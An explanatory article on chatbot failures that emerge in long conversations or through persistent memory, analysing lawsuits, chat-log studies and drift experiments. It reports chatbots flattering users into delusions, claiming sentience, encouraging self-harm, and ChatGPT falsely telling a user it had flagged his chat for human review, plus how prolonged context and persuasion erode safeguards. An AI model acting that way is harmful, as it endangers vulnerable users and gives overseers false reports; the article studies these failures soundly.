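# AI misbehavior that appears only in long conversations or with persistent memory

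## What a chatbot receives as input in a new chat and in a long one

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from a large body of text and write replies piece by piece. Some of their failures do not appear in a short test. A chatbot may recommend a doctor on the first evening and, several hundred messages later, agree with the same user that the doctors are part of a plot. It may also go wrong only for one person, whose account holds months of stored memories and personal instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

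Here, a message is one text from either the user or the model, and a turn is a user message plus the reply to it. Depth is the amount of conversation before a given reply.

### The input as a formula

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A conversation does not change them, though chats can later be used to train a different model. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

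The model also doesn't carry anything over from one message to the next by itself. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the software has to send the earlier messages again with the new one. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same process for Claude. The input at each turn contains the whole previous history plus the current user message, and the reply becomes part of the next input.

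One can therefore write any reply as a random draw from a probability distribution:

p(reply | S, M, C, H, x)

- S is the system prompt, text from the developer or operator that the model receives before the user's messages.
- M is persistent memory, information from earlier conversations that the product stores and supplies in later ones.
- C is the user's custom instructions, standing text that the product adds to every conversation.
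- H is the conversation so far, from both sides.
- x is the new message.

The draw happens token by token, a token being a unit of text somewhat shorter than an English word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

p(reply | input) = p(t₁ | input) × p(t₂ | input, t₁) × p(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) × …

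A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1, it picks at random according to the model's probabilities. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 1 for the chatbot that 38 students talked with for two weeks. At that setting, the same input can produce nine acceptable replies and then a bad one.

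In a new session, M, C and H are empty, so the formula reduces to p(reply | S, x). After n turns, H holds n user messages and n replies. Each reply was sampled at random, so chance differences in early replies become part of the input for later ones. Two people who type the same opening message can get different replies, and their chatbots then receive different input from the second turn on.

With the weights fixed, a change of behavior within a conversation must come from the input, from chance, or from a change to the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may continue with another model once a user reaches a usage limit. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it switches automatically from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking when the weekly allowance runs out. People who chat for many hours are presumably the most likely to hit such limits, so some apparent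 effects of long conversations could come from a switch of model.

The system prompt, S, can also differ between turn 1 and turn 200 of a conversation. Anthropic revises the one in its apps from time to time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these revisions do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which researchers usually test a model. Anthropic also lets developers insert system messages in the middle of a conversation, including reminders that apply to a single turn.

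### How products fill in memory and custom instructions

The user writes custom instructions, can read them, and knows roughly what they are meant to do. Memory has become much harder to inspect. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how memory in ChatGPT has changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, mostly things the user had asked it to remember. In April 2025 it began to draw on past chats as well, through a background process that writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version builds on that process and keeps revising a broader picture of the user.

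OpenAI demonstrates the effect with a harmless example. A user asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general shopping list. With memory, it answers the same question by naming the user's camera, housing and both flash models and recommending a particular trigger.

According to OpenAI, besides past chats, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The user can open a memory summary, which is one form of user profile, the field's term for a short description of a person that is written from past conversations and placed in the model's input. The summary does not include everything ChatGPT can draw on. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so if a user deletes a disturbing conversation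 to start over, part of it may still carry over into the next one.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a different design, in which Claude saves separate topics during a chat so that the next conversation can already use them. This is on by default for individual users, but Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health by default. On paid plans, it can also search old chats. Until July 10, 2026, Claude relied on a daily summary instead, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, so conversations from June and August of that year involve different memory systems.

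According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each question whether custom instructions, past chats or data from connected Google apps could help with the answer. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced that users can also import memories and chat history from another company's chatbot, so a newly opened Gemini account may already contain a long chat history. Similarly, ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response.

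Because of this selection, M in the formula depends partly on x. A tester who borrows an affected user's account and asks about the weather may never trigger the memories that affected the reply when the user asked about a divorce. Labels on personalized replies help only somewhat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label for saved information sometimes appears by mistake, and OpenAI cautions that its list of sources may not show every factor behind a response.

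Keeping M empty takes some care. In 2024 OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* recommended temporary chats for conversations without memory. By late 2026 a temporary chat could use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before starting it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT may use in rare, high-risk situations. These stay on whichever setting the user chooses. OpenAI keeps them apart from personal memory, but they belong in M because they also bring text from an earlier chat into a later one.

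### When the conversation outgrows the context window

The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a model can use for one reply. Everything in the formula must fit in this space, and so must the reply. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a window of 27,000 tokens for free users of its fast "instant" models, and put the room left for the user's own input at about 12 pages. For September 2026, *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, a guide from the browser extension maker AI Toolbox, lists 54,000 tokens for Plus subscribers and 128,000 for Pro subscribers with instant models, and 256,000 or more for reasoning models on paid plans. Most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens for paying users, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*.

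The students in the study by Jain and colleagues sent 90 queries on average, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens, or about 380 tokens per turn. At that rate, 27,000 tokens hold about 70 turns, 54,000 hold about 140, and a million hold about 2,600. The true numbers are lower because the system prompt, memories and reasoning also use tokens.

When H no longer fits, the product can cut it, summarize it or stop the chat. Cutting usually means dropping the oldest messages. OpenAI's API offers this as an option but returns an error by default, according to reference text reproduced in a developer-forum thread, *Conversations API*. Anthropic mentions that chat apps could use a rolling "first in, first out" window. AI Toolbox, a vendor, reports that ChatGPT either drops early messages without notice or closes the chat with a message about maximum length. The claim about dropping messages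 without notice comes only from this vendor. On its pricing page, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT manages a shared context window.

On paid plans with code execution enabled, Claude summarizes earlier messages as the conversation nears the limit and keeps the full chat available for reference. OpenAI offers developers a similar step called compaction, which replaces older material with an encrypted item that people cannot read. The user still sees the complete transcript, but the model works from a condensed version that nobody outside the company can check against it.

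So the model's input can be much shorter than the chat on the user's screen. In a 200-turn chat, the model may receive only the last 70 turns, or a summary plus the most recent exchanges.

### The same question in two inputs

In an invented example, a user asks, "Who takes furniture and a cat at short notice?" The question is either the first message of a new chat or comes after 400 earlier messages (200 turns). In the long chat, around messages 40 to 60, the user wrote about losing a job, hardly sleeping and being a burden to the family. Since then the conversation has mostly been about recipes and a television series. The table adds a variant in which the product has cut part of the conversation to fit a small context window.

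| Part of the input | Fresh session | After 400 messages, all of which fit | After 400 messages, oldest ones cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The app's system prompt | The same, possibly with reminders added | The same, possibly with reminders added |
| M | Empty | Whatever memories the product selects | Whatever memories the product selects |
| C | Empty | "Be direct. Don't lecture me." | "Be direct. Don't lecture me." |
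| H | Empty | 200 turns, including the signs of distress | About 70 turns of recipes and television |
| x | The question | The question | The question |

In the fresh session, the user is most likely moving house, and a list of charities and animal shelters is a good reply. With the full history, the same list would be a failure, because giving away possessions and a pet some time after talking about being a burden is a warning sign for suicide. A careful reply would first ask how the user is doing. OpenAI says of its own product that earlier signs of distress can give an ordinary request a very different meaning.

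With the oldest messages cut, the model is in almost the same position as in the fresh session, although the user has good reason to think it still has the earlier information. Memory might supply it if the product saved something relevant and selects it for a question about furniture.

A bad reply at this depth can have two different causes. The model may have given too little weight to the warning signs in H and answered as it would have answered a stranger. Or H may have led the model to a reply it would not have given a stranger, for instance after 200 turns of agreeing with everything the user said. Fixing the first problem means making the model rely more on the history, while fixing the second means making it rely less.

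### Three patterns that reports often mix

Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot encouraged a delusion in the third week of daily use. At least three things could have happened.

The harm may depend on depth, meaning that the probability of a harmful reply rises as H gets longer while S, M, C and x stay fixed. Length alone may not be the cause, because a longer history also contains more of what the user believes and wants. Jain and colleagues separated the two by comparing replies with no context, with a synthetic conversation that held nothing about the user, with the user's real history and with a memory profile. Some models became more agreeable even with the synthetic conversation. Another test for depth is a replay, in which researchers give the model the recorded conversation up to a chosen message and judge its next reply.

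The harm may instead depend on memory (M) or custom instructions (C). It can then appear at the first message of a new chat, when H is empty, as long as M or C is loaded. A tester using an account that has neither could send a thousand messages without seeing it. To check for this dependence, a tester can send the same message in new chats on the affected account, first with personalization on and then with it off.

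The remaining possibility, which is hard to rule out, is that the model doesn't change during a long chat and a rare harm simply has more chances to occur. If every reply has the same small probability q of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n replies is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in a thousand, that chance is 0.5% for a chat of 5 turns and 18% for a chat of 200. If 1,000 users have chats of 5 turns each and 100 users have chats of 200 turns each, the short chats contain 5,000 replies and should yield about 5 harmful ones, while the long chats contain 20,000 and should yield about 20. Four in five cases would come from long conversations, and a reporter collecting them could easily conclude that length was the cause.

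Measuring the share of replies that are harmful at each depth, instead of counting harmful replies per conversation, corrects for long chats having more replies. But users' messages also change over a long chat, and someone may ask riskier questions in the third week than on the first day. A fair comparison therefore sends the same message at different depths.

In real cases, one pattern can also lead to another. A rare bad reply stays in H, and if it makes another bad reply more likely, a problem that began by chance becomes an effect of the conversation. If the product then saves a memory from that exchange, the effect can carry over into a new chat. Readers often can't tell from a published transcript which of these happened, because it shows H and x but usually not the rest of the input. ChatGPT's shared links, for example, leave out the list of memory sources.

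## Reported harms and what the chat logs show

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. As an example, it said ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". OpenAI added that it was looking for ways to make its protections last from one chat to the next.

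OpenAI gave no number of messages, failure rate, list of affected models or explanation of the mechanism. Since a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, "degrade" presumably means that the same model responds worse to a longer input. It is unclear whether 200 turns about recipes would have this effect, or only 200 turns about suicide. In the hotline example, the long history may make a bad reply more likely, or a user who brings up suicide fifty times may simply have more chances to get a rare bad reply.

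The same statement also describes failures unrelated to conversation length. OpenAI gave the hypothetical example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions, which could happen at the first message. OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block harmful replies, and it acknowledged that they sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. A harmful reply late in a conversation can therefore come from a weakness that was present from the start. OpenAI has since added more safeguards for long conversations.

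### The Raine and Setzer cases

On the day of that statement, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people close to him (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*.

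In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death, blamed misuse of the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts can be partly true, since a chat history can contain a hundred hotline referrals and also replies that no counselor would defend. Someone who samples a few messages from it will probably find the referrals.

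In its August statement, OpenAI mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" but named nobody. The statement supports the general claim that safeguards can weaken, but it does not show whether they did in Adam's chats.

The case is still far from a verdict. In early 2026, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had joined it with 12 other suits so the courts could handle shared questions together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 suits in total and reported that the judge had paused them until a trial judge took over. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August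 the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

An older case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of chatting with invented characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and alleged that its product had drawn him into a harmful emotional attachment. Bloomberg Government reported that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The ruling did not establish what caused the death, because at that stage a judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In January 2026, Garcia, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google told the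 court that they had agreed to settle.

### The Lines complaint, in which memory is central

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on July 1, 2026. His account in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) begins harmlessly in August 2023, when he asked ChatGPT for a cute poem about a pizzeria's Labor Day special. For months he used it only once or twice a month. In 2024 he bought a subscription and began using it several times a week. By that fall he had told it about his diagnosis and medication.

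In February 2025 Lines had a manic episode on a plane. On March 1 he wrote to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that he believed he was "the son of man". When he worried that this might be "a crazy delusion", ChatGPT replied that he was describing a spiritual awakening, possibly a divine calling, and that doubt was "part of the journey". Three weeks later it was writing to him as Jesus. Lines objected at one point that this was "GPT manipulation", but ChatGPT kept replying as Jesus. He survived a suicide attempt at the end of March and spent almost two weeks in hospital. It took him six months to face the logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

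Lines had left ChatGPT's memory on, which was the default. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT stored his diagnosis, treatment, relationships and beliefs, and used them to create intimacy and keep him engaged. They also argue that the stored facts should have set off an alarm, because ChatGPT had a record of his bipolar disorder when it received weeks of grandiose religious messages. The lawyers therefore fault it both for using the stored information too much and for using it too little.

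The quoted chats don't establish whether memory caused ChatGPT's responses, because Lines's own messages in each conversation already contained the delusion. ChatGPT began to draw broadly on past chats only in April 2025, after the suicide attempt, so the memory feature available in March was the simpler list of saved facts. The model also changed, and Tech Justice Law points to updates of GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025, with more during the first half of 2025.

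The complaint compares two exchanges from before and after ChatGPT's memory and chat history with Lines had grown, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that growth. In January 2025, Lines uploaded a photo of his tongue, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to see a doctor or dentist. On April 23, when he asked about severe nerve pain, it called his suffering "proof of your divinity" and, his lawyers allege, did not recommend a doctor. The question, his condition and probably the model version had also changed. ChatGPT had recommended a practitioner for a related health problem only three days before the second exchange, so the earlier behavior had not disappeared altogether.

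Another plaintiff's case fits the memory explanation more closely. Futurism reported that within a day of the April 2025 memory upgrade, ChatGPT told Jacquez, who by his own account was already in active psychosis, that it was a sentient spiritual being. The timing suggests that the upgrade may have contributed, but this is a single case, and Jacquez had already been hospitalized and had many earlier chats.

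Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, considers ChatGPT's memory especially damaging. Brisson said in remarks reprinted by Futurism that people feel "seen, heard, validated" when it remembers everything about them. A support group meets many harmed users but hardly any people who use memory without trouble, so this view is better read as a hypothesis.

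Lines's lawyers cite OpenAI's August 2025 statement as evidence that the company knew about the weakness in long exchanges. Lines brings seven claims, mainly for product liability and negligence, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. No court has ruled on them yet.

### The suits by eight states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They mainly accuse the company of advertising a harmful product as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also object to the collection of children's data. They treat sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery where the user needs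 correction, as a way to keep people engaged and dependent.

OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The courts have yet to examine the states' allegations. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel.

The states coordinated their eight suits and share the same counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the texts, so the suits aren't eight separate findings. They are mainly about what OpenAI told consumers. A state could win on that point without showing that the chatbot's replies got worse as a conversation got longer.

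### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Court papers quote the worst passages from chat logs, but the complete logs also contain the surrounding conversation. The largest published analysis of logs from affected users is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false or grandiose claims.

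From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them to upload their logs. They advertised on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. More logs came from the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some participants. The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no signs of delusion. This left 19 users, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for about 12%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

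Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average works out to about 82 because a few very long conversations sit among thousands of short ones. An apparent spiral was often a series of new chats rather than one long conversation. Some users tried to carry material between chats. One had the chatbot write a ritual text meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. A study that considers only how far into a conversation a behavior appears would miss this, because the pasted text brings old material into a chat with no history.

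#### How the team labeled the messages

After reading several of the logs, the researchers created 28 codes, labels such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "chatbot misrepresents its sentience". There were too many messages (391,562) to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then gave a score from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was usually 7, but it was 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others.

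The researchers then checked 560 messages themselves: for each code, ten that Gemini had marked and ten chosen at random. Gemini agreed with the human majority in 77.9% of cases. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was .566. Given the 77.9% agreement, this implies that about 49% agreement would be expected by chance, so Gemini was a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The humans also disagreed among themselves, with a Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for several raters, of .613.

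Individual codes differ widely from these averages. Gemini's kappa for the code on chatbots misrepresenting their abilities was only 0.08, which is close to chance, so the rate for that code means very little. Because the subject is sensitive, two researchers also checked every message that Gemini had marked for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 marked for violent thoughts, which means more than a third of the second group were false positives.

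#### What they found

| What the researchers counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | User messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | Chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | Chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarizes what the user said | 36.3% | Chatbot messages |
| Chatbot discourages self-harm or refers to help | 56.4% | Cases after suicidal thoughts |
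| Chatbot encourages or facilitates self-harm | 9.9% | Cases after suicidal thoughts |
| Chatbot discourages violence | 16.7% | Cases after violent thoughts |
| Chatbot encourages or facilitates violence | 33.3% or 17% | Cases after violent thoughts |

The last row has two numbers because Moore and colleagues put the rate at a third in their introduction and chart, but at 17% in a passage in the results. They may have confused two rates in that passage, since 17% is close to the 16.7% in the row above. They also give two figures for sycophancy, more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another.

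Whichever number is right, the sycophancy figure needs some care because it includes summaries of what the user has just said, which good counselors and ordinary chatbots also produce. The code for grand significance is more informative. In one example, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

The replies to suicidal thoughts bear directly on OpenAI's hotline example. In roughly four out of ten cases, the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor referred the user to help in the next few messages. But the researchers did not separate these cases by how far into the conversation they occurred. The percentage therefore can't show whether the failure rate differed between early and late messages, as it would have to for the data to support OpenAI's explanation.

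### Why love and sentience appear in longer conversations

Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, and chatbot claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The researchers suggest that such topics may promote heavy use or result from it, and that safeguards in these areas may weaken over many turns.

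The analysis behind this is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others. In simplified form it is:

log R = a + b × code + c × position + error

R is the number of messages left in the conversation. The code is 1 if the current message contains, say, romantic interest, and 0 if it doesn't. Position is how far through the conversation the message comes, as a fraction. R is e^b times as large for messages with the code as for messages without it, so "more than twice as long" means b is greater than about 0.69.

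The regression uses the content of a message to predict how much conversation follows. Testing OpenAI's claim would instead require predicting a message's content from the amount of conversation before it.

The control for position makes the result even less informative about how far into a conversation romantic messages begin. If two messages each come exactly halfway through their conversations, one 20 messages long and the other 400, then 10 messages remain in the first conversation and 200 in the second. Once position is fixed, more remaining messages (a larger R) just means a longer conversation. The result shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but not whether they first appear at message 3 or message 300.

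Suppose a user starts a chat every evening with a declaration of love and stays for hours because they want a companion to talk to. The same user also asks for pasta recipes in separate chats of six messages. Romantic messages will then be concentrated in the long conversations, and the regression will give a large b even if the chatbot is just as romantic at the third message as at the three-hundredth.

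Differences between people can produce the same pattern. Lonely users, for example, may both write more affectionately and talk for longer. The researchers adjusted their error bars to account for many messages coming from the same person, which makes the uncertainty estimates more realistic but does not compare each user with themselves. Causation may also run the other way, with warm replies keeping people in the chat, a concern the researchers raise when they discuss excessive use.

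Another result in the same paper suggests that the last few messages are an important part of the input. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The user's latest message could explain much of this, however long the conversation had been. Testing whether a long history adds anything requires keeping the new message the same and varying what comes before it. Later experiments do this, including some with DelusionEval, a test built on the same logs.

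### A transcript of more than a million words

Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness when he began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over 21 days in conversations that convinced him he had found a formula that could take down the internet. Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he also came to believe he had uncovered a message from aliens and that the new mathematics had made ChatGPT sentient. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and each time it reassured him.

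Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) notes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that it is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. The transcript has more than a million words, too many for any context window listed above for ChatGPT, so by the end the model could not have received all of it at once.

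Adler tested the chatbot's messages with classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed earlier that year to study users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with the user and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique. Because Adler ran the classifiers afterward, his results show that OpenAI had the means to detect the pattern, but not that anyone at the company received a warning while Brooks was chatting.

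The classifiers measure how agreeable the messages were, which doesn't by itself show that the behavior changed over time. If 85% of the messages on the first day also showed unwavering agreement, then the behavior was present from the beginning and only its consequences grew. Comparing the rate on the first day with the rate in the third week would show whether it became more common.

At the end of the transcript, ChatGPT made false claims about its own abilities, a failure that is easier to verify. When Brooks realized that the story was false, he wrote that it had to be reported to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally". Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically set off a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later it described the conversation as "marked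 for human review". None of this was possible, because ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a chat, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email.

It is less clear whether the length of the conversation contributed to the promise. A chatbot without an accurate list of its functions might make the same promise in a new chat if a user asked it to report something. Anyone could test this by sending Brooks's request as a first message, ideally many times. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly evaluating its honesty about them, which would make sense in either case.

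Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. After he protested that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He later sued. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists his suit beside the Raines', so it is now part of the same unresolved litigation.

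### What self-selected logs can show about frequency and cause

Everyone in these logs either volunteered because something had gone wrong or came through a journalist or a support group. The log study, Adler's reading and the news reports are also not independent samples, because Brooks helped connect Moore and colleagues with participants, and several of those participants had already appeared in the press.

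Such a collection of harmful conversations cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody knows how many comparable users had no trouble. Without ordinary logs for comparison, it also cannot show which chatbot behaviors are typical of harmful conversations. For example, if 80% of the chatbot messages in harmful conversations are sycophantic, that is four times the ordinary share if the ordinary share is 20%, but hardly different if it is 75%. The study has no comparison group, and its authors caution against using their codes to identify delusional conversations.

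OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Tech Justice Law. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people (Tech Justice Law writes 800,000, which does not follow from the numbers it cites). The estimate doesn't cover how ChatGPT replied to these users, how long they had been talking to it or whether they would have been unwell anyway.

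Cause is even harder to establish. Lines had a manic episode on a plane before he told ChatGPT that he was the son of man. Mania can make a person talk for hours, so the illness may have lengthened the conversations, and the conversations may have worsened the illness. The logs cannot show how the same episode would have gone in March 2025 if the chatbot had told him to call his doctor.

A single log can still prove that a product is capable of a certain reply, such as ChatGPT telling a user in crisis that it had alerted human reviewers when it had not. Logs also preserve the order of events, so a reader can check whether the user or the chatbot first brought up a grand discovery, and they supply realistic conversations for replays.

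AI companies would have to provide most of the data for the missing comparison between users who were harmed and those who were not, because they hold both groups' conversations. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern led to no reported harm. If the companies also shared ordinary conversations, researchers could calculate the percentage of bad replies at message 10, 100 and 1,000.

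## How earlier messages change the model's next reply

An experiment, unlike chat logs, can keep the final question the same while changing what comes before it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context window with text, and then asked the same question again.

In some runs, another model debated the tested model or spent ten rounds trying to persuade it, for example with facts or appeals to empathy. These runs used 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas. In other runs, the tested model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did its own web research. The questions in those runs came from political surveys. The table shows how often the tested model's stated position changed.

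| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Geng and colleagues also had the models choose actions that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6% of cases. For GPT-5 and Claude, most of the change in stated positions came in the first few rounds of persuasion, but their actions kept shifting up to round ten. A tester who asks only for the model's opinion could miss a change in its actions that grows as the conversation gets longer.

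These percentages include changes from accepting a request to refusing it, so they do not measure how often models became less safe. Each safety question was a request that one model accepted and the other refused. Claude, for example, often refused and was then likely to persuade its partner that the request was harmful. The researchers also chose topics on which models tend to disagree, and the percentages include any answers that would have changed by chance if the models had been asked again.

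To find out which part of the reading mattered, the team masked the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question. This had no consistent effect, so the models were probably responding to more than a few relevant arguments. The researchers suspect the overall framing of the texts, but say the detailed mechanisms are unclear. Other research suggests five possible mechanisms, several of which may operate in the same chat.

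### Early instructions lose influence

A system prompt stays in the model's input throughout a chat unless the product cuts it, but the text around it keeps growing. Most language models are transformers, which use a step called attention. For each new token, the model assigns a weight to every earlier token, and these weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is:

π = sum of the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens

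If every token had equal attention weight, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention in a 1,000-token input and 1% in a 10,000-token input.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt (such as "Always reply in French"), talk to each other for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the message to one chatbot with a test question, and used a small program to check whether the reply still followed the system prompt. In 200 conversations with Llama 2 70B, the chatbot followed its own system prompt less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

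The team also tracked attention in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share π stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had weighted all tokens equally, π would have fallen slightly with every new token, so the growing number of tokens alone doesn't explain the pattern. Li and colleagues describe attention decay and instruction drift as occurring together, which doesn't establish that one causes the other.

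They then raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbot followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, especially in later turns. But giving an instruction more weight could help even if attention decay wasn't the original cause, and the overview in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still presents that explanation as a hypothesis.

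Newer models also show the drift. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations with simulated users, using style and format instructions from real chats. When the user gave one instruction at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, and by at most 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user added three instructions one after another, the share of replies that followed all of them fell by 63%.

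In another version of the test, the user replaced the instruction with a new one every ten turns. Each time, the models' compliance returned to about the level of the first turn, even at turn 41. This suggests that distance from the instruction matters more than the conversation's total length. The history still had some effect, because compliance then fell faster than it had at the start. In a smaller example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit at turns 2 and 3 and kept to it again after a reminder at turn 4.

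It is less clear how much this explains about safety. The instructions in these tests were text at the start of a conversation, while much of a chatbot's caution comes from training and is stored in its weights, which don't get further away as the chat grows. Fading can explain why a chatbot stops following a rule in its system prompt, or a user's early request to be told the truth. It explains less well why a chatbot gradually stops refusing things it was trained to refuse.

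### The model continues its own earlier replies

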